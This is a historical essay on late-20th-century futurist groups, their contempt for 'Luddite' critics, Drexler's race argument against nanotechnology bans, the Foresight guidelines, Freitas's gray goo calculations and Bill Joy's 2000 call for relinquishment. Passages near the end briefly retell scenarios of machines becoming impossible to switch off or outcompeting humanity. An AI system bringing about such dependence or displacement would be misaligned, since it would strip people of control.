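# How early futurist circles treated technology skeptics as the main danger, and how risk became a safety agenda

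## The futurist circles, their critics and the surviving records

Between the late 1980s and about 2010, a few small groups of futurists, mostly in the United States and mostly in touch by email, argued over technologies that did not yet exist, such as machines that build things atom by atom, computers more intelligent than people, and treatments that would end aging. Several of their ideas and members later shaped AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. In the 1990s, though, much of the alarm in these groups was about people who wanted to stop, slow or heavily regulate a technology. Members called such people "Luddites", and some members, perhaps many, thought Luddites were more dangerous than the technologies.

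### Four circles

The Foresight Institute was the oldest of the circles, and it was concerned with danger from the beginning. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, the first book-length account of what people now call molecular nanotechnology. The machines it proposed would assemble materials atom by atom. They might cure most disease and make space travel affordable, but they might also quickly produce vast arsenals or copy themselves without stopping. The same year, Drexler and Christine Peterson, then his wife, founded Foresight to prepare the world for nanotechnology and to work toward its safe use.

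The Extropians were more boisterous. In 1988 Max O'Connor, a British philosophy student who later renamed himself Max More, and a fellow student who used the name Tom Morrow started a magazine at the University of Southern California called *Extropy*, a word they meant as the opposite of entropy. *Cosmos-Politanism* (2024), by the historians Duncan Bell and Apolline Taillandier, describes their outlook as a fusion of libertarian politics with transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as aging and fixed intelligence. A mailing list followed in 1991 or 1992, and the Extropy Institute in 1992. Members discussed cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them), uploading (copying a mind into a computer) and the Singularity (the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the break in history that would follow). The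 group was always small. McClellan (1995), in *Up, up and away*, counted about 360 paid members and another 500 people following the list, and More told him that the Institute was scraping by. The magazine reached more people, with several thousand subscribers before it moved to the web in 1997, according to Ben Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed*.

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who had started out on the Extropian mailing list, founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 with David Pearce, a British utilitarian. They wanted academic respectability and, according to Bell and Taillandier's history, room for politics other than libertarianism. By about 2005 the association had some 3,000 members in more than 100 countries, and volunteers did all its work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another Extropian, founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to bring about the Singularity through AI. In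 its first years the institute consisted of little more than Yudkowsky and a few backers.

The groups' memberships overlapped. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *a double feature on the extropians*, lists Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Drexler and the economist Robin Hanson among the prominent Extropians, and Cordeiro writes in *The Principles of Extropy* that he served as a director of both the Extropy Institute and the World Transhumanist Association. Their members did not all think alike, and Bostrom's association existed partly because some transhumanists were embarrassed by the Extropians' politics.

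### Luddites, old and new

The original Luddites were skilled textile workers in the English Midlands and North who broke machines between 1811 and 1817 in the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. They did not oppose machinery in general. Binfield (2004), in *Writings of the Luddites*, explains that the Nottinghamshire stocking-makers had two complaints: employers were using wide frames to produce shoddy material that they cut up and sewed into stockings, and they were hiring "colts", workers who had not served the seven-year apprenticeship that the law required. War had shut off export markets, food was expensive, and the frames were within reach. *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*, from The National Archives, describes the petitions and public protests that accompanied the machine-breaking. The government sent troops, made frame-breaking a capital crime, and hanged 17 men at York in January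 1813. The attacks then died away, partly because of this repression and partly because the government lifted its trade restrictions, food grew cheaper and some employers made concessions on wages. Binfield regards any use of the word "Luddite" outside that setting, whether as an insult or as a self-description, as ignorance of the history.

Some critics of technology called themselves neo-Luddites. In March 1990 Chellis Glendinning, a psychologist in New Mexico, published *Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto*, which called for the dismantling of nuclear, chemical, genetic, electromagnetic, television and computer technologies. Glendinning had just finished a book about people injured by asbestos, pesticides, radiation or medical devices. By her own account, birth control pills and the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine device, had caused her twenty years of severe illness. Her ally Jerry Mander,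 a longtime campaigner against television, was interviewed for the Los Angeles Times' *Stop the World* (1992). He was especially upset by *Mind Children*, a 1988 book in which the roboticist Hans Moravec foresaw intelligent machines that would evolve without us and leave human culture behind. Mander expected the larger technologies to end in "probably the destruction of humanity as well". The Extropians also took Moravec's forecast seriously and had *Mind Children* on their recommended reading list, but in 1992 it was Mander, the neo-Luddite, who drew the frightening conclusion from it.

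Kirkpatrick Sale, a contributing editor of *The Nation* and author of *Rebels Against the Future* (1995), gave the neo-Luddite movement a history. His survey of the movement, reprinted in Crow's Nest Distribution's *The Neo-Luddites*, defines it broadly, including asbestos victims, antinuclear marchers, French farmers burning tires over a trade treaty, and Indian villagers fighting a dam. It also includes Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who wanted "a moratorium on progress" and accepted the Luddite label. Sale held that a technology's consequences are inherent in it, so a nuclear plant could not be good even if saints ran it. He was ambiguous about violence. He pointed out that most of the thinkers in his survey broke nothing, but he wrote with open admiration of activists who had sunk two Icelandic whaling ships. In January 1995 he smashed a computer on stage. Utne's *The Luddites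 are Back* recounts that later that year he bet Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine $1,000 over whether technology would have wrecked the world by 2020.

Sale's roster also includes Jeremy Rifkin, though Rifkin used a lobbyist's methods and wanted legislation. He ran the Foundation on Economic Trends in Washington, which fought the spread of biotechnology, and wrote books against the foundations of industrial society. His call for a worldwide moratorium on genetically modified organisms prompted a series of threads on the Extropian list in August 2000.

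Between 1978 and 1995 Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, a former mathematics professor living in a cabin in Montana, mailed or planted 16 bombs, which killed three people and wounded 23. In June 1993 he maimed a computer scientist at Yale and a geneticist in California, both from professions that Extropians admired. Two years later he demanded that the *New York Times* or the *Washington Post* print his 34,390-word treatise and, according to Barnett's *20 Years Later*, threatened to go on killing if they refused. The *Post* printed it as a pullout on 19 September 1995. *Industrial Society and Its Future* (FC, 1995), which Kaczynski signed "FC", opened by calling the Industrial Revolution and its consequences a disaster for the human race. The FBI had asked Sale to review the manuscript. Sale rejected the bombing but, according to The Nation's *April 3, 1996*, agreed with Kaczynski that "revolution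 is necessary", adding that he could not work out what kind. Glendinning (2012), who knew Sale, remembered a "wry, earnest, and somewhat introverted intellectual". Futurists who lumped Sale in with the Unabomber were being unfair, but the connection had some basis.

Glendinning and Sale had already broadened the meaning of "Luddite" before the futurist circles stretched it further, but these critics applied the word to themselves. In March 2000 a poster on the Extropian list dismissed Bill Joy's essay on giving up dangerous technologies as "pretty standard Luddite stuff" and wondered only how a cofounder of Sun Microsystems could have written it. More replied that he had not read the piece yet and would pass on any comments to Joy. By June 2001, when *Techies vs. Neo-Luddites* (Angelica 2001) used "neo-Luddites" for the opponents of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and AI alike, the label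 covered a murderer, a Washington lobbyist and the chief scientist of a computer company.

### Optimism and limits

The hostility predated all of these people's books. More grew up in Britain in the 1970s, which he described to McClellan as "a miserable decade" in which everyone expected the world to end. The best-known text expressing that mood was *The Limits to Growth* (1972), in which a team at MIT used a computer model to argue that population and industry would reach the planet's limits within a century. More (1996) answered it directly in *The Extropian Principles*. He wrote that resource limits "are not immutable" because market prices encourage people to conserve and find substitutes, and migration into space will bring in more energy and material, so growth need not be restrained. He accused "apocalyptic environmentalism" of hallucinating catastrophe and trying to strangle human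 evolution. His reading list included, near the top, *The Ultimate Resource*, in which the economist Julian Simon argued that ingenuity outruns scarcity. People who believed they had already seen doomsday forecasts fail had some reason to discount new ones.

The Extropians also had political reasons to oppose Rifkin's moratorium. In More's view, coercion was unacceptable even for the public good, and he promised to resist anyone who used the state to impose a judgment about what was safe. A moratorium needs a state to enforce it, usually several, so a libertarian would object to one whether or not modified genes were dangerous. Extropians had a personal stake as well, because they hoped to live for centuries if the research moved fast enough. When explaining why they cared about the environment, More was frank about this self-interest: "It's not our children and grandchildren Extropians are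 worried about. It's ourselves."

More wrote in the *Principles* that Extropians "favor careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", though in the same sentence he refused to stifle anything. It would therefore be wrong to quote the document as a manifesto for recklessness. Its weakness is in how he thought about risk. He treated it almost entirely as something people weigh for themselves, as with an untested drug, and asked for the freedom to do so. That approach works tolerably well for drugs, but it offers little protection against a self-copying machine, which could harm people who never agreed to the risk.

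Version 3.0 of *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) dropped the attack on apocalyptic environmentalism, replaced "spontaneous order" with "open society", and acknowledged that changes to complex systems have unintended consequences, but it left the careful-and-cautious sentence unchanged. It is also unclear whom More was speaking for in either version. In an exchange on the list, *Re: The Extropian Principles*, Hanson told More that he wanted to find out what members actually had in common, and had no interest in promoting an "extropian idea" that most of them turned out not to hold.

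### What survives

The richest record is the Extropian mailing list, but its public archive begins on 25 July 1996, less than four months after Kaczynski's arrest. Before then the list was private, and a member needed the writer's permission to forward a message. More (1996), in *Re: History/archive of list*, confirmed that one reason was to let people speak without word getting back to their employers. Freeman (1996), in *History/archive of list*, considered the old discussions "essentially lost". When Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, heard that nobody had kept the early years, he compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. More, in *Re: Nextropians*, told him to relax because he had practically all of it, though a private copy is of little use to historians. What Extropians wrote to one another while the bomber was still at large, including in the week the *Post*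 printed his manifesto, is therefore mostly out of reach. Anyone who says that fear of violence drove their hostility is partly guessing.

A few fragments circulated outside the list. Wilson (1994) forwarded one of them, *Extropians List Statistics 5/23*, to another list. It covers late May and early June 1994, when 21 people sent 24 messages and More alone accounted for 18 percent of the text. This was a quiet period, but the list had about 500 readers the following year, so the figures suggest that only a small share of readers posted.

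Almost too many records survive from 1996 on. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* puts the archive at about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, with a gap of about a year and a half before the successor list's archive begins. The dates are unreliable. The index for August 2000, *Extropians*, holds 1,633 messages dated from 1996 to 2036, presumably because some senders had set their clocks wrong. Some authors are missing too, because a remark often survives only as a quotation in someone else's reply. Reading only the results of a search for "Luddite" would be misleading, because the threads on Luddites and on Rifkin in that August index are far outnumbered by those about soy, copyright, stem cells, new planets and whether Yudkowsky should change his name.

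Other kinds of record have their own biases. More than fifty people commented on drafts of the World Transhumanist Association's founding FAQ, and a text written to satisfy that many people will not record their disagreements. Press releases were written to recruit. Memoirs are the least reliable, because the writers know how events turned out, and some of them, especially Yudkowsky, changed their minds along the way. An institution's description of itself can also change over time. The Extropy Institute's later *Principles of Extropy* says that the principles took shape in the late 1980s to address "opportunities, challenges, and dangers", but the 1996 version is mostly about the opportunities.

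### The claim and what would count against it

In September 2000 Greg Burch, a regular on the list, warned that the "opponents of science and reason" were better organized and more ideologically unified than their rivals, and that a backlash could upset the timelines everyone on the list had come to see as more or less inevitable. He named Joy and Rifkin. Molloy (2000), in *Re: Dystopian Fearmongers Strike Again*, agreed that well-funded Luddites usually win but was doubtful about the backlash. Burch feared delay, and neither passage is about bombs.

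The claim is that early futurists saw the people who would stop them as the main danger. Calling someone a Luddite is weak evidence for this, since a person can despise an opponent without fearing him. Better evidence would be members explicitly ranking skeptics as more dangerous than the technologies, or spending scarce money and time fighting the skeptics. The claim would be weaker if members had studied the technologies' dangers before outsiders pressed them to, had themselves asked for restrictions, or had changed their plans after reading a critic. It would also be weaker if the alarm about Luddites came from a handful of prolific posters.

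Someone who believes that nanotechnology could kill everyone, but that a ban would only hand it to less scrupulous developers, fits awkwardly on either side. That person will see advocates of a ban as a serious threat because they believe the technology is dangerous. Drexler and Peterson's institute had to deal with this problem from the start.

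## The Foresight Institute: planning for nanotechnology's dangers while opposing a ban, 1986 to 2000

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* promoted nanotechnology and also described its worst outcomes. He called machines that build atom by atom "assemblers", and those that could copy themselves "replicators". He warned that artificial "bacteria" that could consume almost anything might spread like pollen and turn the biosphere to dust within days, a scenario people in the field came to call "gray goo". Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) traces the concern back at least to a 1972 lecture by the physicist Freeman Dyson. The warning hurt Drexler's effort to win people over to the technology. According to Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*, many scientists avoided taking his proposal seriously because they did not want to be blamed for dangers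 they thought impossible.

He was at least as worried about governments. He argued that nuclear weapons can destroy a country but cannot occupy it or rule its people, so a disarmed nation could still resist an invader. An aggressive state with nanotechnology and advanced AI, however, could seize and rule, or exterminate, "even a nation of Gandhis".

### Why Drexler thought a ban would fail

After describing nanotechnology's dangers, Drexler used his twelfth chapter to consider whether people could stop its development. He argued that if individual researchers refused to do the work, others would carry on. Citizens could lobby for laws against it, but they could win only where the people hold power, so even complete success would leave the lead to a more repressive state. He also thought such campaigns would waste activists' energy and alienate researchers who shared their worries. He understood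 the appeal, since stopping a local polluter does reduce local pollution, and he expected the idea to "seduce many minds", but he called it a strategy to be shunned.

He thought a verifiable worldwide ban was more promising, but gave two reasons why it would probably fail. The first was that negotiators would have no natural place to draw the line. Nuclear weapons work stands apart from other activities because it needs rare isotopes, but biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, as ordinary computing does to AI, and each step along the way would bring medical, military and economic benefits. The second was that inspectors would have little to look for. Reactors and missiles are large, but replicators would be microscopic and AI software has no physical size, so nobody could be sure that some laboratory, or eventually "some hacker in a basement", was not close to a breakthrough.

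The remaining option was to suppress the research by military force. One power would have to conquer rivals armed with nuclear weapons and then watch the whole world forever, while resisting the temptation to do the research itself. If its vigilance slipped, a threat would emerge in secret, and nobody would have been free to work openly on defenses.

Drexler was nearly as critical of the alternatives to stopping. He argued that a secret crash program would alarm the Soviet Union, which might attack while it still could. A balance of power would not last, because with fast replicators "a lag of a single day could be fatal". He thought joint development with the Soviets was more practical than it sounded, but on its own it would give both sides terrible weapons without a shield against them.

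Drexler did want some delay, provided it was "selective, intelligently targeted" and gave people time to prepare. He thought activists would be essential for this, as long as they tried to guide the technology instead of halting it. Bostrom later coined the term "differential technological development" for a similar idea, speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones. Drexler did not dispute the ban movement's fears, but he thought its success could be a disaster for the democracies because he believed the technology was powerful enough to decide who ruled the world.

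### A lead, a sealed laboratory and a shield

His own plan began with the "cooperating democracies", which in 1986 led the world in software and biotechnology. He thought they should keep a lead large enough to proceed carefully, because people who thought they were losing the race "might well panic". They should do the early work in sealed laboratories and give the public only limited assemblers, machines that could make only approved products. The Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, a chapter of the later popular book *Unbounding the Future*, adds that once an experimental device had passed inspection, anyone could have it cheaply, so few people would have a reason to break the rules.

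Drexler wanted to use the time gained to develop what he called active shields, automated systems designed to protect without threatening. His simplest example was a satellite defense that would fire only at a massive flight of missiles, whichever side launched it. Its owners could not use it to attack or to blockade space, and no general would command it from day to day. He imagined a shield against replicators that would work more like an immune system, spread through the environment in advance and hunting for intruders. He argued that defenders have the advantages of fighting at home, with stockpiles, local knowledge and allies, regardless of the details of the technology.

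Drexler hoped to reassure the Soviets with open institutions and an offer of participation, and he wanted the democracies to avoid threatening any government's control of its own territory. But a chapter earlier he had predicted that the leading force would probably use its strength to make sure "no opponents are allowed to catch up", which would have made the Soviets hard to reassure. He did not resolve this tension. He admitted that the result would be a concentration of power greater than any in history, and he asked for checks, balances and public scrutiny to contain it.

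### The race argument, step by step

Put together, Drexler's reasoning gives the fullest early version of the race argument, which holds that if responsible developers stop, less responsible ones will get the technology first:

1. Molecular nanotechnology is possible, and ordinary research leads toward it in small steps.
2. The gains along the way are large, so somebody will keep going.
3. Nobody can verify that everyone has stopped.
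4. A ban would therefore restrain mainly the people who keep their promises, and somebody less scrupulous would arrive first.
5. Whoever arrives first will gain an overwhelming advantage.
6. A responsible leader could use that advantage to build a defense that holds.
7. So responsible developers should try to lead, and should not stop.

Freitas and Merkle later summarized the argument in two premises: attempts to block the research will fail, and they will mostly slow down the responsible groups that would have built the defenses.

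It is still unclear whether the technology is possible. In June 2015, GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* found no consensus on the question and little academic attention to it. A ban and a race are equally pointless if the machines cannot exist, and there is not yet anyone to race against if they are possible but decades away. The physicist Mark Gubrud made roughly the second point at Foresight's fifth conference, writing in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud 1997) that no country led the race to build assemblers "because there isn't any race and no one is even close".

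Gubrud also doubted that the promised gains would lead anyone to develop nanotechnology quickly. The United States had built the atomic bomb under a compelling threat. Without one, he expected skepticism to prevail, so immediate returns would have to justify the work on nanotechnology. But he expected governments to rush to develop it once assemblers seemed about five years away. Drexler's premise about gains looks sound for that final stage, but much weaker for the decades before it.

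The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, prohibits germ weapons but provides no inspectors to verify compliance. The Soviet Union helped to sponsor it and then secretly ran an enormous germ-weapons program, which Russia's president acknowledged only in 1992. This is a very clear example of the cheating Drexler worried about. Yet most countries with the skill to make such weapons seem to have left them alone, and the Soviet Union did not come to dominate the countries that kept the treaty. So the likelihood that someone will cheat is not enough to show that a ban is worse than no ban. Whether cheating ruins a ban depends on how much the cheater gains, and germ weapons are unreliable and no match for a nuclear deterrent. If nanotechnology would be as decisive as Drexler believed, the treaty's partial success gives little reason to expect a nanotechnology ban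 to work. The treaty was also easier to keep because a country could give up germ weapons and keep its whole pharmaceutical industry.

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, have confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that its members declared. Syria nevertheless used chemical weapons after joining. The inspectors succeeded with factories and thousands of tons of material, the kind of thing Drexler agreed people could inspect. He also conceded that a nanotechnology ban could be verified by putting each side's experts permanently inside the other's laboratories. He thought this would be as demanding as full cooperation, so his argument was that verification would be politically difficult, not that it was impossible.

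The fifth and sixth steps, on the leader's advantage and what it can achieve, look weakest. Gubrud expected the cost of an early breakthrough to rise so steeply that even an all-out national effort would gain a few years at most. Nuclear arsenals would still deter attack during those years, and he thought the leaders of a democracy would be reluctant to strike a large country that had not provoked them. Several powers would then acquire the technology at about the same time. Each could multiply its arsenal very quickly, each would fear being late, and close contact between their forces would give an advantage to whoever struck first. He concluded that the world would need arms control, verification and collective security, and that trying to stay ahead put it "on a course toward the next world war". Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, another chapter of *Unbounding the Future*,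 describes a similar scenario in which power blocs start secret military programs and the strategists who play out the possible wars "come away shaken".

Drexler's analogies for the shield, home advantage and immune systems, show that defense sometimes works, but immune systems evolved alongside the germs they fight, and people can die of a new one. His stronger argument was that automated engineers working a million times faster than humans could give the leader a million years' worth of design in one year. This assumes that the leader already controls an AI that powerful. Drexler supported that assumption only with a brief analogy, that AI systems should be able to restrain AI systems because ideas restrain ideas and institutions restrain institutions.

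The argument is strong against a ban in one country but much weaker against an international agreement. It also gives no good reason to think that a race among several powers would be safer than a ban.

### The guidelines of 2000

By 1990 the physicist Gerald Feinberg was urging Foresight to open the "broadest possible public debate" on the ethics of nanotechnology. *Feinberg Anxious for Policy Discussions* (Shafer, 1990) reports that he feared it might already be getting too late for some of the technologies. The community talked about safety rules for most of the decade. In February 1999 Foresight and a sister organization, the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, held a weekend workshop in Monterey, California, to draft them. The twelve listed participants include Drexler, Peterson, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, and Greg Burch from the Extropian list. They met more than a year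 before Bill Joy's essay appeared, so outsiders' alarm cannot explain the draft. Joy did influence the public version. He joined a discussion of it in May 2000, and the editors adopted his suggestion that developers be required to carry insurance.

Version 3.7 of the Foresight Institute's text starts with eight general principles. Practitioners should write and follow professional guidelines. Everyone should have access to finished products unless they threaten global security, but not to the technology for making them. People should be legally liable for accidents and prosecuted for deliberate misuse. Those who refuse to follow the rules should lose access to patents, technology and markets where possible. Designers should build safety mechanisms into their devices. Nations should find ways to restrict misuse without obstructing peaceful or defensive work. Developers should respect ecology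 and public health, and any regulation should be specific, clear and no heavier than necessary.

The principles for development are closer to engineering:

- Artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment.
- Developers should discourage evolution within self-replicating manufacturing systems.
- Whatever information a system copies should be free of errors.
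- Designs should limit the spread of replicators and make them traceable.
- Developers should study environmental effects and confine them to the intended ones.
- Industry should regulate itself where it can, with cheaper insurance for firms that certify their compliance.
- Only responsible parties who accept the guidelines should get the means of development, though anyone may have products that satisfy them.

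The rules for individual devices are more specific still:

- A replicator that carries its own blueprint should encrypt it so that any copying error scrambles the whole.
- Encrypted instructions should deter piracy and irresponsible copying.
- Developers should discourage mutation outside sealed laboratories.
- Replicating systems should leave audit trails.
- Devices should have built-in limits, such as dependence on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that nature lacks, a need for broadcast signals in order to replicate, control paths that leave no part able to work alone, and a programmed date on which they stop.
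- Developers should secure their designs against leaks.

Only one of the technical rules, the one against replication in the wild, is worded as a requirement ("must"). Nearly all the rest are advice that the drafters hoped firms would adopt voluntarily. Their model was the set of rules that the US National Institutes of Health had issued for recombinant DNA about 25 years earlier, which privately funded laboratories continued to follow although they were not required to. Voluntary rules can guide careful researchers but do little to stop a hostile state or a terrorist, as Drexler acknowledged after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In an article that appears in The Kurzweil Library's *Nanotechnology*, he called the guidelines an excellent start but noted that they "primarily address accidents", which left the harder problem of preventing deliberate abuse unsolved.

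The Monterey group applied the race argument to treaties. It said that a perfect ban could in theory avoid the risks, but that a ban that was 99.99 percent effective would leave the technology to the 0.01 percent who evaded it. That argument holds only if those few could develop the technology themselves. Gubrud thought that a serious effort would cost billions of dollars and that no small team could manage it in the near term. If so, a ban that stopped nearly everyone might delay the technology for a long time. The group granted that there were "reasonable arguments on both sides" and endorsed no treaty. It also observed that moral repugnance might have held back biological weapons, which are fairly easy to make.

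The drafters opposed a ban, but they also wanted later versions of the guidelines to become specific enough for a legally enforceable framework, perhaps with certified laboratories, random inspections and stiff penalties. They accepted that enforcement would be imperfect but argued that unpredictable inspections could deter violators, an argument that could also support a ban. Announcing the guidelines on 14 June 2000, in Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000), Merkle defended continued research with the familiar argument that vigorous work in democracies would inform public discussion and "pre-empt secret development by undemocratic regimes".

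### Freitas and the arithmetic of gray goo

Before 2000, nobody had systematically worked out how fast gray goo could spread. Robert Freitas, a scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, where Merkle also worked, tried to in April 2000, citing Joy's essay as one of his prompts. His paper, *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000), called the conversion of living matter into machines "ecophagy", meaning the eating of the environment.

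He first considered replicators that copy themselves without pause. Their total mass follows M(t) = M₀e^(t/τ), where M₀ is the starting mass and τ the replication time. The smallest plausible machine that could live off the biosphere would contain about 70 million atoms, weigh 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms and take perhaps 100 seconds to copy itself. All life on Earth weighs about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, and 23 percent of that is carbon, the machines' main building material. On these figures, a single replicator could use up the biosphere's carbon in about 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours. Wind would take about a month to spread the machines around the world from one site, but an attacker who released them at a million sites could cut that to 40 minutes.

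Heat limits how fast the replicators could multiply. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of them would give off about 100 megajoules, which the planet could lose only by radiating it into space. To find the shortest possible final doubling, he set the replicators' heat plus sunlight equal to the radiation from a surface at a given temperature. That radiation grows with the fourth power of the temperature. Replicators that warmed the Earth by no more than about 4°C, which he thought was near the level climatologists would detect immediately, would need about 20 months. Faster ones would warm it more and be easier to detect. The 20 months seems to cover only the final doubling, and his own formula makes the whole heat-limited phase about twice that long, so he may have understated the warning time.

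Much of this depends on the figure of 100 megajoules. Drexler had calculated that nearly reversible chemistry might in theory need a thousandth as much energy, and at that efficiency the last doubling could take about 1,000 seconds without boiling the water in living things. Freitas answered that nobody had a design close to that efficient. Some of his other scenarios are also less reassuring than the headline figure. Solar-powered replicators drifting in the air could dim sunlight by 1 percent, about the least that instruments can detect, after 1.85 days and block it completely about three and a half hours later. He proposed finer dust monitors and fleets of non-replicating robots that would sweep the air with nets, with 88 kilograms of robots at each of a million launch sites. These robots would themselves be advanced nanotechnology and would have to be built beforehand.

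He considered an accidental outbreak highly unlikely, because designing a machine that could digest every living thing would take long, deliberate work. An attacker might do that work, let the machines multiply quietly and then switch them to destruction. Defenders have three advantages while the machines are multiplying: they can prepare in advance, they don't need to replicate as they fight, and breaking a machine is easier than building one. Once the destruction starts, only the first advantage remains in full.

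Freitas therefore called for an "immediate international moratorium" on artificial-life experiments in nonbiological hardware, meaning experiments with self-copying machines that forage for themselves. He exempted biological work, which already had rules, and computer simulations. He also wanted satellites to watch the Earth for hot spots and a long-term research program on countermeasures. The argument that a ban would let violators pull ahead applies much less to his moratorium, because most developers had little to gain from a foraging replicator when they could use the "broadcast architecture", in which machines replicate only while they receive outside instructions. A state that wanted a replicator as a weapon would still have a reason to cheat.

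In the Extropian list's thread on the paper, a critic asked why anyone should "call attention to ourselves now", at the risk of a media fuss and "a ban on all nanotechnology". The paper was a narrow safety proposal from a supporter of the technology, but the critic objected that it might encourage the people who wanted to stop everything. Others argued over the substance. Hal Finney thought that a global defense would be so sophisticated that gray goo could have ended the world many times over before the defense was ready. Robert Bradbury replied that existing sensors could find very small hot spots.

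Drexler eventually moved away from the scenario. After *Engines*, he favored designs that put molecular manufacturing inside a desktop machine with no free-roaming parts. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, he wrote that the chief danger was what people would choose to do with the technology in a world of economic and strategic competition.

### How Foresight wrote about its opponents

In *Engines*, Drexler showed no contempt for the people who might try to stop nanotechnology. He expected them to be mistaken but regarded them as potential allies. Foresight's weblog, Nanodot, was less restrained in tone. It posted each item under a joke "department", and in 2000 the Foresight Institute's editors filed a reply to Joy under "relinquishment-regarded-as-harmful". Relinquishment was Joy's word for giving up a technology judged too dangerous. The editors filed an essay by the computer scientist Jaron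 Lanier, a critic of techno-utopians, under "una-bummer". One editor, who mentioned his own "extropianism", summarized Lanier's position as "I am right and virtuous, and you are all evil and deluded", though he admitted that this was uncharitable.

On the same page, someone conceded that Joy "has a point here", and that it was important, though not new. The Turning Point Project, a group critical of technology, ran an advertisement in the *New York Times* that quoted Joy's fears. Bryan Bruns, a Foresight member, told readers that its paragraphs on nanotechnology were "reasonably accurate" when he introduced the *Reason* article "Dystopian Fearmongers Strike Again", which the Extropians also discussed on their own list. Another member, Pat Gratton, borrowed the writer Jane Jacobs's distinction between traders and guardians, and found virtually no guardians in Foresight. He worried that members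 would fail to take seriously the concerns that came naturally to guardians, and would then be unprepared when they took their ideas to the public.

The tone was sometimes harsher. In early 2001 the Foresight Institute relayed a *Reason* report on a New York gathering of "technophobes" and "self-declared luddites" under the line "The gods themselves contend in vain", which left out the quotation's other words, "against stupidity". About the same time, an editor who signed as "CP" responded on its weblog to a newspaper account of another debate with Joy. CP sighed for "some higher-quality debate" and promised to attempt one at the next members' meeting.

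These short posts by several people show a habit of mockery without much fear behind it. Foresight differed from the Extropians more in what it was willing to do about danger. Max More rejected state coercion in matters of safety, whereas the Monterey group accepted criminal penalties and looked forward to inspections. One person could hold both positions. Burch, for example, helped draft the safety rules nineteen months before he warned the Extropian list of a backlash.

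## Bill Joy's call to give up dangerous technologies, 2000

Bill Joy knew more about technology than skeptics were usually assumed to know. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he produced the university's version of Unix and the text editor vi. He later co-founded Sun Microsystems, helped design three microprocessor architectures and contributed to Java. He had also co-chaired a presidential commission on information technology. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) appeared in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*, a magazine known for its optimism, and proposed that people stop developing the most dangerous new technologies.

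The essay was national news before most readers could buy the magazine. Markoff (2000) called Joy "an unlikely prophet" who was breaking ranks with a self-congratulatory industry. In Joel Garreau's *Washington Post* report of 12 March, Joy said he meant the warning to recall Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb. The internet pioneer Stewart Brand told Garreau that Joy was "the adult in the room".

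### From a hotel bar to relinquishment

Joy dated his alarm to the autumn of 1998, when he met Ray Kurzweil, the inventor of a reading machine for the blind, in a hotel bar at a conference. Kurzweil was arguing with the philosopher John Searle over whether people would become robots or merge with them. Joy had considered such ideas science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil. Kurzweil gave him part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

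One long passage in the book troubled him most. In it, machines come to do everything better than people can. People might then hand over more and more decisions until they depended on the machines so completely that switching them off would be suicide. Or a small elite might keep control and have no further use for everyone else. Kurzweil reveals only on the next page that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wrote the passage. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, and Joy felt he could easily have been the next target. He called Kaczynski criminally insane and "clearly a Luddite", but added that "simply saying this does not dismiss his argument". Joy began handing the book to friends and watching how they reacted when they learned who had written the passage.

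Joy found a similar forecast in a book by Hans Moravec. Moravec compared people to the marsupials of South America, which nearly all died out after more efficient mammals arrived from the north. He predicted that robot industries would compete for matter and energy, driving up prices until humans could not afford to live. When Joy showed these passages to the computer designer Danny Hillis, Hillis said that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

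Joy's own argument is about self-replication. A bomb explodes once, but an engineered organism, nanomachine or robot that can copy itself may become many. He called the three fields "GNR", for genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Twentieth-century weapons had required rare materials, secret information or large facilities, so mostly governments built them. Companies were developing the new technologies for profit, and Joy expected that individuals or small groups could eventually misuse them with "knowledge alone". He relied on other people's guesses for the odds of extinction. The philosopher John Leslie put them at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil, a self-confessed optimist, gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through".

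Joy had known about some of these dangers for years. He read Drexler's *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s and found it soothing, because if abundance was coming, he didn't need to stay up all night solving problems. At Foresight's first nanotechnology conference, in 1989, he told the audience that they could not do the science and ignore the ethics. Physicists then persuaded him that nanotechnology would not work anytime soon. In the summer of 1999 one of them, Brosl Hasslacher, told him that electronics built from single molecules had become practical. Joy concluded that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, enough for the robots that Kurzweil and Moravec expected. He reread Drexler and was dismayed by how little he remembered of the long section on dangers.

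Joy took the Manhattan Project as his historical model. Physicists built the bomb because they feared Hitler would get one, but they carried on after Germany surrendered, and Joy thought momentum explained this better than the reasons they gave. They went ahead with the first test even though an early calculation had suggested a small chance of setting fire to the atmosphere. In 1946 a plan to hand nuclear work to an international agency failed, and the arms race followed. Joy wanted his own profession to act before its breakthrough, and he thought it had an advantage over the physicists because no war was forcing it to hurry.

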